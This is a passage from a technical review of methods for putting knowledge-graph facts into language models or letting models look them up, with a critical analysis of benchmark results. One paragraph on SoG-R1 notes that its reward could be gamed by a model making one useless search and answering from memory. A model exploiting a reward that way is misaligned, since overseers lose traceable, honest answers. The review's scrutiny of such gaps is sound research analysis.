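SKILL's gains were smaller than those from an earlier experiment with the same 11-billion-parameter T5. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained the model for 100,000 extra steps, as many as SKILL used at that size, on ordinary Wikipedia sentences with a name or date hidden. This raised its TriviaQA score by 9.0 points, from 42.9% to 51.9%, and its NaturalQuestions score by 2.4 points, from 32.8% to 35.2%. Training on SKILL's triples raised the same two scores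 by 1.3 and 0.5 points.

The two runs differ in several ways, including that half of SKILL's training was on web text, but the gap on TriviaQA is large enough to matter despite these differences. Roberts and colleagues provide good evidence that further training can add usable facts to the weights. Their results also weaken the case for taking those facts from a graph, at least for general trivia, where Wikipedia's sentences cover much that Wikidata's relations leave out.

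### Model size and SKILL's gains

Moiseev and colleagues report that larger models gain more from training on triples, and they expect the gains to keep growing with size. On FreebaseQA, training on triples beat the control, training on extra web text, by less than 0.1 points for the smallest model, 1.3 for the middle one and 3.1 for the largest. But the extra web text helped the two smaller models and lowered the largest model's score from 45.0% to 44.1%. Compared with the same models without extra training, the gains from triples are 0.8, 2.4 and 2.2 points, so the largest model gained no more than the middle one.

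The web text probably also harmed the 11-billion-parameter model in the triple run, so the control gives the better estimate of what the triples contributed. But a developer deciding whether to use the method would start from the untouched model and should expect a gain of about 2 points. The WikiHop results are more favourable to the claim, with gains of 1.8, 2.3 and 2.9 points over the untouched models.

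The largest model also trained for only a fifth as many steps as the others, to keep the cost manageable. If the batches were equally large, it was trained on each triple about 1.4 times, versus 7 for the smaller models. With a full run, it might have learned more, or lost more because of the extra web text. The three models therefore differ in more than size, so a trend based on them is a weak guide to what a much larger model would gain.

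### SKILL on small graphs

The most impressive result comes from WikiMovies, a graph of about 135,000 triples about films, which the 800-million-parameter model should have been able to memorise completely. The model went through the triples roughly 380 times. Moiseev and colleagues then tested it on MetaQA, a set of questions built from the same graph. On one-hop questions, which need only single triples (for example, which films Paresh Rawal appears in), accuracy rose from 24.5% to 71.5%, while the web-text control scored 23.5%.

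This is the clearest evidence in SKILL that a model can use facts learned as bare triples to answer questions in ordinary English. The model also trained on some 96,000 one-hop questions from MetaQA, which helped it apply the triples to English questions, but the control trained on those questions too.

Accuracy hardly improved on multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. For example, one question asks for the directors of the films that Laura Kerr wrote, so the model has to identify the films first. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 33.6% on two-hop questions and from 42.3% to 43.4% on three-hop questions. The model had apparently stored most of the individual facts but could not combine them. Moiseev and colleagues suggest that isolated triples do not show how the facts in the graph connect, and other researchers have since studied this failure directly.

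*KITLM* (Agarwal, Gawade and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from KELM's, tested the SKILL method on aviation. No code for SKILL was available, so the team wrote its own version and applied it to T5 with 770 million parameters, using a graph of about 193,000 triples from American air accident reports. On one-hop questions, the model scored 52.9% without further training, 51.4% after training on web text alone, and 54.7% after training on web text and triples. With aviation text and triples, it scored 56.8%.

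These gains of 2 to 4 points are much smaller than the 47-point gain on MetaQA. One likely reason is less repetition, because this team went through its data only 20 times. The questions also leave less room for improvement. T5 must have known about hardly any of these accidents, so its score of 52.9% without the graph suggests that many answers are easy to guess, such as "airplane" for the category of an aircraft.

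The same team also trained T5 on triples without any text. One-hop accuracy on MetaQA was 23.9%, no better than without the triples, and two-hop accuracy fell by half to 15.8%. *KITLM* attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a model had learned. If that is right, mixing in ordinary text is essential to the method. But the paper's comparison figure of 71.5% for text and triples matches SKILL's published score to the second decimal, so it probably comes from the original run with 380 passes. The different number of passes may therefore explain much of the gap.

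### Why common answers crowd out rare ones

SKILL trains the model to make the right answer more probable, but doesn't train it against wrong answers. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that this neglects half of the problem, because common facts can make wrong answers about rare ones more probable. In their invented example, the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears in the training text a thousand times as often as the statement that brand B's shoes are blue. The model may then learn that "red" follows "shoes are", whatever the brand.

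In the notation of the paper, the model ought to learn P(o | s, p), the probability of an object o given both the subject s and the relation p. For rare subjects it falls back on P(o | p), which ignores the subject. If the common fact appears ξ₁ times in the text and the rare one ξ₂ times, Liu and colleagues describe training as partly maximising

ξ₁ · P(o₁ | s₁, p) + ξ₂ · P(o₂ | s₂, p)

where ξ₁ is far larger than ξ₂. A model that always answers o₁ gets the whole of the first term and loses very little on the second.

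Both probabilities could be high at once, so the formula does not force a model to take this shortcut. The argument needs a further assumption, for example that the model lacks the capacity or training to learn every subject separately and so learns the easiest rule first. Whether that happens has to be tested by experiment.

There is some evidence for the view that facts should be trained into the weights. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that frequent facts tend to override rarer ones, and that these errors increase with the logarithm of the dominant fact's relative popularity.

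*When Not to Trust Language Models* describes the same tendency on PopQA. When a relation had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined models' wrong answers to questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. Across the three sets of questions, roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named an entity more popular than the right one.

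The lower end of that range does not support the theory, because wrong answers picked at random might fit the pattern as often. For films, the typical wrong answer was a less popular director than the right one. The pattern was strong only for basketball players, where ChatGPT was least accurate and repeatedly gave the same well-known cities. Crowding out therefore seems to cause errors, but mainly for relations with few likely answers.

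### How PretrainRL works

Liu and colleagues want to raise the probability of the right answer and lower that of common wrong answers in the same training run. To find the wrong answers the model prefers, they use beam search, which builds several answers to each question word by word and keeps the most probable ones at each step. They remove the right answers and count how often each remaining answer comes up for each type of question, such as questions about composers. The 20 most frequent wrong answers for each type form a pool, and each training question gets five drawn at random from its type's pool.

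The training objective has two parts:

L = L_pref + λ · L_next

L_pref = −log σ( β · log[π(a⁺ | q) / π₀(a⁺ | q)] − β · log[π(a⁻ | q) / π₀(a⁻ | q)] )

L_next = −Σ log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a⁺ the right answer and a⁻ a wrong one. The current model assigns the probability π, and a frozen copy from before the training assigns π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the strength of the preference (0.1 in the experiments), and λ sets the weight of the second part. L_pref is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers normally use to fit chat models to human preferences. L_next is the ordinary next-word loss on the question and its right answer.

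The preference loss is not enough on its own because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose the right answer falls from 1% to 0.5% while the wrong one falls from 40% to 4%. The first logarithm is about −0.7 and the second about −2.3, so the gap has widened and the loss has fallen, even though the right answer is now less probable. The next-word loss prevents this by directly rewarding a higher probability for the right answer.

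### PretrainRL's results on PopQA

The experiments used base models (those not trained as chat assistants) from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Meta's Llama 3. The table shows percentage accuracy on PopQA.

| Extra training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 23.7 |
| Preference loss only | 9.7 | 13.1 | – | 15.7 |
| Next-word loss only | 30.0 | 38.5 | – | 13.4 |
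| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7 | 48.6 | 63.4 | 50.2 |

For the Qwen models, most of the improvement comes from continued training on the facts, and the preference loss adds 8 to 10 points. The Llama comparison is hard to trust because continued training on the right answers somehow lowered accuracy by 10 points. On a second set of about 16,000 Wikidata facts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 20.7% to 46.2% with both methods, and to 37.4% with continued training alone. That set comes from *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that repeating facts too often during pretraining makes recall collapse.

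The choice of wrong answers affects the result. When Liu and colleagues drew them from the most popular entities instead of the wrong answers the model was most likely to give, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.8%, less than with no preference loss. This supports the idea that the method works by suppressing errors the model is likely to make.

The paper also claims, on weaker evidence, that the models already knew many of the facts but ranked common answers above them. Before training, the right answer was among Qwen3-4B's 50 most probable answers for 31.6% of the PopQA questions, and among Qwen3-14B's for 41.6%. After training, Qwen3-4B answered 37.7% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 63.4%. Many of those answers had not been in the top 50 before, so the training must have either taught new facts or brought out known ones that had ranked very low.

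In the paper's example of a hidden fact, the model was asked what Yungay is the capital of and ranked "Yungay Province" 29th, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. That answer repeats the name in the question, so the model could have produced it without knowing anything about Yungay.

### Whether PretrainRL was tested on its training facts

Liu and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test questions. They removed duplicates from PopQA, which left 12,518 questions, and repeated them three times to get about 38,000 training samples. Three times 12,518 is 37,554, so the training data appear to contain every test question, in the same wording and with its answer.

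The PopQA scores therefore measure how well a model memorised a list of answers, not whether it hallucinates less in general. They are still useful for comparing training methods, since the Qwen models trained with only the next-word loss saw the same answers and remembered fewer of them. The paper's comparison with commercial models is unfair, because those models were not trained on the answers right before the test. Even after this training, Qwen3-4B missed more than 60% of the questions.

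The method might even make a model less accurate on facts outside the training set, because it trains the model to avoid the common answers to a type of question, and those answers are often right. A test on well-known facts outside the training set would show whether this happens, but the paper does not report one.

A further experiment, meant to show that the method works at a larger scale, used EntityQuestions, another set of questions from Wikidata. Accuracy rose from 16.4% to 28.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 21.5% to 31.4% for Qwen3-8B. The paper gives the size of this set as 17,000, 170,000 and 1.75 million questions in different places, while its breakdown by relation adds up to 174,797. This last figure is the most detailed and probably the right one, which would make the experiment about a tenth of the size given in the main text.

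### PretrainRL's effect on other abilities

Training on a narrow list of facts can damage a model's other skills. Liu and colleagues therefore tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition mathematics). The table also shows the scores that Qwen's developers published for the same base model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

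| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4 | 71.8 | 83.6 | 14.5 |
| After PretrainRL | 52.0 | 66.1 | 81.0 | 17.2 |
| After plain fine-tuning | 31.8 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Before training, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 73.0 | 72.6 | 87.8 | 54.1 |

PretrainRL clearly did far less damage than plain fine-tuning, but plain fine-tuning was a very weak baseline. The fine-tuned model's score in school arithmetic fell from 83.6% to 0.5%, a drop so extreme that the model may have stopped writing out its working, or had some other fault that a more careful run would have avoided.

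The paper reports no noticeable decline after PretrainRL, which is true on MMLU. But the model's starting scores in the paper are below its developers' own, by 20 points on MMLU and 40 on MATH, so the test procedure probably understated the model's ability. The starting scores on BBH and GSM8K are more reliable because they are close to the published ones, and the model lost 5.7 points on BBH and 2.7 on GSM8K. The same method increased Qwen3-4B's correct answers on PopQA by about 3,100.

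## The view that facts should stay outside the weights

PretrainRL's gain on PopQA required a training run, and correcting any of those facts would require another. If a company appoints a new chief executive, the old name stays in a model's weights until further training replaces it, and nobody can inspect the weights to check which name they store. In a knowledge graph, the same correction means editing one triple. Some researchers therefore leave the facts in the graph and train the model to look them up as it writes. A reader can then trace a statement to its triple, and a small model can use far more facts than its weights could hold.

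ALIGNed-LLM and REALM also use outside facts, but they receive those facts before they start to answer. A model that makes its own lookups has more to learn. It must detect mid-sentence when it needs a fact, query for the right one and use the result, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### The knowledge graph language model

*Barack's Wife Hillary* (Logan et al., 2019) introduced an early model of this kind, the knowledge graph language model (KGLM). The paper's main example is a sentence describing Super Mario Land as a 1989 platform game that Nintendo published for its Game Boy console. An ordinary language model whose training text contained this sentence still gave "PlayStation" a higher probability than "Game Boy".

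The KGLM keeps a local graph, which holds the entities that the text has mentioned so far and their triples. At the start it is empty. Once the model has written "Super Mario Land", the game and its Wikidata triples enter the local graph. When the sentence reaches "published by", the model makes four choices:

1. Mention type: the next word can belong to an entity linked to the local graph, to a new entity or to no entity. The model chooses a linked entity.
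2. Parent entity: of the entities already mentioned, it chooses Super Mario Land as the one the fact is about.
3. Relation: of the game's relations, it chooses "publisher".
4. Object: the relation leads to Nintendo. If it led to several objects, the model would pick one at random.

The model then either writes a word from its ordinary vocabulary or copies one from the list of Nintendo's names. Copying lets it produce names and dates that never occurred in its training text. Nintendo's triples join the local graph, so the model can later reach "Game Boy" either as the game's platform or as a Nintendo product.

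The choices use the same TransE vectors as ERNIE. The network's internal state contains one part for choosing a parent, h_p, and one for choosing a relation, h_r. With v for the TransE vectors,

P(parent p) ∝ exp(v_p · h_p)

P(relation r) ∝ exp(v_r · h_r)

P(new entity e) ∝ exp(v_e · (h_p + h_r))

The first line compares the entities already mentioned, the second the parent's relations, and the third all the entities in the graph. The sum in the third line follows TransE's rule that subject plus relation should be close to the object. The vectors also cover entities that don't appear in the training text, so the model can choose a game or a company that was missing from it.

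Training requires text in which each name is already linked to the triple that explains it. Logan and colleagues produced 600 such articles using Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker and a search for matching names and dates. Gaps in Wikidata carried over into this data. For example, Wikidata had no triple connecting Super Mario Land to side-scrolling games, so the genre appears in the training data as a new and unrelated entity.

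On test articles, the KGLM had a perplexity of 44.1, compared with 74.8 for AWD-LSTM, a strong model of the time that learned from the same text. A version that could copy names but ignored the relations between entities scored 76.1, so the improvement seems to come from the relations. The KGLM's figure is an estimate, because the exact probability of a text is a sum over every possible way of linking its names, and there are too many to compute.

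To test the models' knowledge of facts directly, Logan and colleagues chose six relations and wrote one sentence pattern for each, such as "X was born in". They then judged by hand whether the first word each model produced was correct. The table gives the percentage that were correct. The last column is for a KGLM that was given the correct entity for X instead of relying on an entity linker.

| Relation | GPT-2 (small) | KGLM, automatic linking | KGLM, correct entity given |
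|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Birthplace | 14 | 85 | 94 |
| Birth date | 8 | 61 | 65 |
| Spouse | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| City and state | 62 | 4 | 9 |
| Book and author | 0 | 25 | 61 |
| Average | 15.3 | 29.3 | 38.5 |

AWD-LSTM got none right, so the graph clearly helped a model trained on so little text. But the KGLM's lead over GPT-2, which was trained on more than eight million documents, depends on the two relations about births. On the other four, GPT-2 averaged 17.5% and the KGLM with automatic linking averaged 7.5%.

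The KGLM named no capitals, and it placed St. Louis in the state of "Oldham". The graph contained the facts about cities and states, and Logan and colleagues attribute the model's failure on them to its choice of relation. The right state was among the model's five most probable words 59% of the time, close to GPT-2's 62%. A fact in the graph is therefore of little use if the model doesn't select the right relation for the sentence.

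The test is also crude because only the first word is judged. "New" counts as right for Paris Hilton's birthplace, New York City, but the KGLM's "1981", her birth year, also counts as right. "The" counts as wrong after "The capital of India is", although the sentence could still have ended correctly.

In a last experiment, the researchers edited a single triple, Barack Obama's birth date. With the real date in the graph, the KGLM's three most probable words after "Barack Obama was born on" were "August", "4" and "1961". When they changed the date to 21 March 2013, the words became "March", "21" and "2013". The change required no retraining, which is an advantage over training facts into the weights, although this is one example and not a measured success rate.

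### Large Memory Language Models

The KGLM depended on articles that human editors had already linked. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) automated this step for about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small set of passages. Because it had sometimes used information from later in the passage, a filter removed the 10% of its annotations that were hardest to predict from the preceding text. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 then learned from the remaining annotations to annotate the rest of the text.

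The annotations form a database of 54.6 million triples. They also turn the training text into a record of lookups. After the words "Napoleon was born on", for instance, the text contains a query with the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "Birth Date", then the value "August 15, 1769", and then the same date again as part of the sentence. Training uses the ordinary next-word loss but skips the looked-up values:

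L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions t outside V

V contains the positions of the values that the database returned and of the marker that closes each lookup. The model therefore isn't trained to predict Napoleon's birth date inside the lookup. It does learn to predict the second copy of the date, but this is easy because the first copy is already in its context. It has to learn when to query the database, what to request and how to copy the result.

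When the trained model writes a query, a program compares it with the database by meaning and inserts the value of the closest entry. Exact matching would not work well, because the annotator named relations freely and produced 8.5 million different names. If no entry is similar enough, the program inserts "unknown". Zhao and colleagues did not train the model on such cases, so it has not learned what to write after a failed lookup.

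The researchers trained four models of this type, called LMLMs, and four ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text. The FActScore figures come from 100 biographies per model. T-REx is the part of LAMA drawn from Wikidata, here limited to sentences that end with the missing word. A response counts as correct if the missing word is among the first five words the model writes.

| Parameters | FActScore, ordinary model | FActScore, LMLM | T-REx, ordinary model | T-REx, LMLM |
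|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 10.7 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| 176M | 10.1 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 54.1 |
| 355M | 14.4 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| 382M | 14.0 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 58.1 |

The gain in factual precision is large, and the largest LMLM comes close to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 34.0. The 382-million-parameter LMLM wrote 33.7 atomic facts per biography, compared with 32.4 for its ordinary counterpart, so the higher precision did not come from saying less. The gains on T-REx are less certain. On a stricter measure, based only on the first token of the answer, the same LMLM scored 34.6% and the ordinary model 34.5%.

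Both tests also pushed the models to use the database. For the biographies, Zhao and colleagues raised the probability of the markers that start a lookup, and for T-REx they forced a lookup at the blank. Without these interventions, an LMLM might look up fewer facts and score lower.

Even with this help, about two thirds of the statements in the biographies were unsupported. Zhao and colleagues' sample biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura suggest one reason. The ordinary models failed to identify him, and one described an ancient settlement by that name. An LMLM correctly looked up his position and birth date. It then looked up the club he moved to, retrieved "Groningen", and wrote that he moved there in August 2016, a date that no lookup had supplied. A sentence can thus combine a true value from the database with an invented one, and readers can't tell which is which unless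 the lookups stay visible.

The database can also be wrong, because a language model extracted its contents. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that such errors are easy to trace. Although someone still has to do the tracing, this is an advantage over errors in the weights.

### Whether the facts really leave the weights

Switching off the database shows how much the model still stores in its weights. The FActScore of the 382-million-parameter LMLM fell from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below the ordinary model's 14.0. Its T-REx score fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, far below the ordinary model's 52.0%. Leaving the values out of the loss evidently reduced memorisation, so the model recalls fewer facts than an ordinary one whenever the database is unavailable or lacks an entry.

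Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the method harms language understanding. On five multiple-choice tests, the 382-million-parameter LMLM averaged 37.8% and the ordinary model 37.7%. Random guessing would give 30.7%, so neither model had much language understanding to lose, and the result is weak evidence about larger models.

Facts should be easy to delete if they are only in the database. The TOFU benchmark tests this with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A model learns about all of them, then has to forget some well enough that a statistical test cannot distinguish it from a model that never learned about those authors. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. Their model passed the test and lost none of its other abilities, while negative preference optimisation, a leading method that changes the weights, caused some loss of those abilities.

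This is good evidence that deletion works when the database holds every relevant fact under known entries, as Zhao and colleagues assumed for TOFU. A real person's details are harder to remove because they may appear in many entries under different relation names, and because some knowledge remains in the weights, as Zhao and colleagues concede.

### The comparison with document retrieval

A developer can keep facts outside the model without using triples. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared this with their method at 355 million parameters, using the top four passages from Wikipedia. They report that retrieval scored lower than their method on FActScore (20.1 against 23.9) but higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%).

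The two systems did not start from the same model, however. The comparison includes a row for a "standard" model with scores of 15.2 and 28.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, that word means a model trained on the same Wikipedia text as the LMLM. But the scores in this row are those of OpenAI's off-the-shelf GPT-2, and an appendix confirms that the retrieval test used GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. With both starting points included, the comparison looks like this:

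| Model, 355M parameters | Training text | FActScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 15.2 | 28.4 |
| GPT-2 with retrieved passages | Web pages | 20.1 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary model | Wikipedia | 14.4 | 44.9 |
| LMLM | Wikipedia | 23.9 | 58.7 |

On FActScore, the two models started close together, and lookups added 9.5 points while retrieved passages added 4.9. But the LMLM was trained with lookups throughout, whereas GPT-2 was never trained to use retrieved passages or to follow the instruction that came with them. A model trained for retrieval might well close the gap of 3.8 points. On T-REx, retrieval scored 17 points higher, even though GPT-2 started 16.5 points behind the model trained on Wikipedia. With a fair baseline, retrieval's lead might be larger still, although some of the test sentences may appear word for word in the retrieved passages.

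The experiment therefore supports keeping facts outside the weights but gives no good reason to prefer triples to documents. Zhao and colleagues recommend documents for questions that need longer or less structured knowledge and suggest combining the two methods.

### Knowledge that does not fit triples

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Cornell University, gives two reasons to abandon triples. The first is their limited coverage. A triple can record when a treaty was signed, but it is a poor format for explaining why the negotiations nearly failed. The second is that written queries are brittle, because the model has to name an entity and a relation in words that match the database.

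Their model, Co-LMLM, stores short pieces of text instead. When it needs a fact, it writes a marker, and its internal state at that point serves as the query. A program finds the stored vector closest to this state and inserts the text that belongs to it. Training again leaves the facts out of the next-word loss and adds a second loss, which teaches the model to form good queries:

L_match = −log [ exp(f · q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f · qₖ / τ) ]

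Here f is the model's state at the marker, q is the vector for a question whose answer is the missing fact, the qₖ are the vectors for all questions in the training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when f is much closer to its own question than to the others. Training applies the loss in both directions, from facts to questions and from questions to facts.

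Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the triple-based LMLM for comparison and trained all the models on the same Wikipedia text. The table shows the results at 360 million parameters. SimpleQA consists of short, deliberately difficult factual questions.

| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM with triples | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
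| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FActScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Replacing triples roughly doubled the scores on TriviaQA and nearly quadrupled them on SimpleQA. Some of the gain may come from the larger store, which has about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for the triples. On T-REx, where every answer comes from a triple, the two formats tied, and the advantage over the ordinary model was only 1.1 points, much less than in the 2025 experiments.

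A version of Co-LMLM that was also trained on general web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result shows how much a store of facts can help a very small model. But the other two models answered from memory, so Co-LMLM might not beat them if they could search too.

Most of this version's remaining errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong text, and very few from misusing the right text. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model had also often skipped lookups it needed. The KGLM had much the same weaknesses with capitals and states.

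The results don't favor knowledge graphs, since the method improved when it stopped using one. But without a graph, outdated facts are presumably harder to find. An editor can look up a fact in a graph by its subject and relation. Co-LMLM's entries are readable and refer to their source documents, but an editor would have to find every entry that states the outdated fact among 240 million snippets.

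### Failed lookups and edited facts

Other researchers start from an existing graph. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, June 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to query YAGO, which contains 109 million facts. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 practice paragraphs from YAGO triples, with a query wherever a fact was needed. Each of 99 relations has its own symbol in the model's vocabulary, so the model cannot query a relation that the graph lacks. A separate program identifies the entity each query refers to.

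KARLA also learns to continue from its own knowledge when a lookup fails. Crespin and colleagues trained this behavior by replacing the answer with a failure signal in 10% of the practice queries. When they made every lookup fail, the four-billion-parameter model still answered 24.7% of PopQA questions, about as many as before the training. The fallback keeps the text fluent but brings back the risk of hallucination. The model did not learn to abstain, although a failed lookup would be a natural point to do so.

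The table compares KARLA with the untrained models and with a simpler method that puts all the graph's triples about the entity in question into the prompt.

| Qwen3 size | PopQA, untrained | PopQA, triples in prompt | PopQA, KARLA | FActScore, untrained | FActScore, triples in prompt | FActScore, KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.4 | 54.5 | 78.6 | 22.8 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.7B | 22.3 | 55.0 | 79.0 | 23.7 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
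| 4B | 23.4 | 56.2 | 80.9 | 24.2 | 56.8 | 58.9 |
| 8B | 27.3 | 58.7 | 80.6 | 26.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |

On PopQA, the smallest model with lookups did almost as well as the largest, as one would expect if the facts are no longer in the weights. The test suits the method because its questions come from Wikidata, YAGO's main source, and Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia titles.

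They also write that KARLA outperforms triples in the prompt on both tests, but on FActScore only the four-billion-parameter model does. KARLA also relied heavily on a short description of the person in the prompt. Without it, that model's FActScore fell from 58.9 to 39.1, well below the score with triples in the prompt. For writing biographies, then, the trained lookups have no clear advantage over putting the relevant part of the graph in the prompt.

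The advantage of keeping facts outside the weights is clearer when facts change. Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about each of 400 entities with those of another entity of the same type, so Paris might get London's population and area. They then asked 1,072 questions about the altered facts. KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time without any retraining. With triples in the prompt, the figure was 87.3%, and only 77.8% for the best-known quarter of entities, because the model sometimes gave the answer it had learned in training instead. Models fine-tuned on the new facts needed hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable accuracy.

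This extends the Obama experiment to a proper test, and it is the best evidence for keeping facts outside the weights. But it also shows the danger of a faulty graph. All of the new "facts" were false, and KARLA repeated them almost every time, so a model trained to use the graph over what is stored in its weights will copy an editor's mistake as readily as a correction.

The fixed list of relations is another restriction, since adding a relation requires further training. Crespin and colleagues also expect errors in identifying entities to matter more in ordinary use, where names are ambiguous, than they did on PopQA.

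### Training models to search a graph

Many questions need more than one lookup. To name the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees, for example, a model must first find the state, Washington, and then its capital, Olympia. Models that had memorised triples, as in SKILL, hardly improved on these multi-hop questions, and KARLA leaves such questions to future work. In 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to train models for multi-step lookups. The model attempts a question several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely.

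SoG-R1, the model that Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, describe, is a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It can call a search tool that lists the triples around any set of entities in Freebase. It first learned by imitation. A much larger model received the formal database query for each training question, which spells out the path to the answer, and followed that path with the search tool. SoG-R1 learned to reproduce these searches without seeing the query. Reinforcement learning came next, with the reward

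r = g · m · f(n)

Here m is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The factor g is 1 only if the model searched at least once and ended its answer in the required format. f(n) starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 for each search beyond a set number, to a minimum of 0.3, so that correct answers found with fewer searches score higher.

On Complex WebQuestions, a set of multi-hop questions, SoG-R1 answered 88.7% correctly, while the same base model without a graph answered at most 42.0%. Imitation alone accounted for most of the gain, reaching about 86%, while reinforcement learning alone reached only 63.0%. The model needed training to benefit from the graph. On WebQSP, an easier set, the untrained model answered only about half of the questions correctly with the search tool, compared with 62.2% without the graph.

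These scores depend on favourable conditions, since each question comes with its starting entities already linked to the graph and training requires a formal query for every question. Sun and colleagues expect lower accuracy if the model has to identify the entities itself, and they have not tested graphs other than Freebase.

The reward also doesn't enforce Sun and colleagues' rule that the model may not fall back on its own memory. It checks only that the model searched once and gave the right answer, so a model could make one useless search and then answer from its weights. This would matter little to someone who only wants the answer, but it would defeat the purpose of a system whose answers are supposed to be traceable.

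Something similar happens in other systems. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often models that search Wikidata retrieve the evidence for their answers. One system, Plan-on-Graph, prompts GPT-4o mini to search without special training. On a test called GTSQA, it answered 39.3% of questions correctly, but the right answer appeared in its search results for only 35.7%, so at least 9.2% of its correct answers must have come from memory or guesswork. The true share is probably higher, because the model will also have answered some questions wrongly after finding the answer.

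Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers did not solve the problem. KG-R1, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way, failed to retrieve 46% of the supporting triples. That figure includes questions the model got wrong, and a question can have more than one valid path to its answer, so it is not the share of correct answers that lacked support.

The team's own method, FoG, pays the model for evidence as well. It builds training questions by starting from a known triple and replacing a name in the question with a description that rests on further triples. Each finished question thus comes with a list of the triples that support its answer. The additional reward is proportional to

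coverage = supporting triples retrieved / all supporting triples

and counts each triple only the first time the model retrieves it. When the researchers paid for repeat retrievals too, the share of searches that fetched a triple the model already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%.

With the evidence reward, coverage on GTSQA rose from 51.4% to 58.6%, and the share of correct answers rose from 47.0% to 50.5%. Nothing else in the training changed, so the reward seems to have caused both improvements. The model still missed about 41% of the supporting triples. No reward can prevent failures where the model follows the right path but the next triple in the graph is missing or wrong. For such cases, *Clearing the FoG* proposes that the model learn to recognise when the graph is insufficient and search elsewhere.

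## Whether the gains come from the facts

When a model looks up facts, researchers can check the record of its searches to see whether a right answer rests on a triple it retrieved. Training leaves no such record. If a model scores two points higher after training on a graph, the facts are one possible reason, but the model has usually received several other things with them that could also explain the gain.

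A model trained on a knowledge graph has also trained for longer, often on extra text. It may have more parameters, from new layers or a table of vectors. The added material also adds noise to its input, which can help by itself because a model that sees varied versions of the same examples is less likely to memorise their accidental features.

A control is a second model that receives all of this except the facts. Some of the experiments described so far had partial controls. SKILL included a model trained on the web text alone, which accounts for the extra text, and K-Adapter included an untrained adapter, which accounts for the extra parameters. Neither control shows whether the model needed those particular facts. Testing that requires replacing them with irrelevant facts while keeping everything else the same.

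### Random facts and noise

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this swap for five methods on 12 datasets. Besides ERNIE and KnowBERT, they tested K-BERT, which inserts triples into the sentence as text; LUKE, which adds entity vectors to RoBERTa; and KeBioLM, which adds them to a biomedical model. In most of the tests, the model has to find or classify the names in a passage, or classify the relation between them. In SQuAD, it answers questions about a passage it can read, and in WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

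Each method normally matches the names in a sentence to entities in a graph and gives the model the facts or vectors for those entities. Fu and colleagues instead supplied random entries from the same graph, so a sentence about a telephone company might come with a fact about a river. They did this both when fine-tuning the model for the task and when testing it. For three of the methods, they also tried Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve).

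The table shows some of the results. Each score is an average over five runs, except those in the "no graph" column, which come from earlier papers. All are F1 scores except KnowBERT's, which is accuracy.

| Method and test | No graph | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | – |
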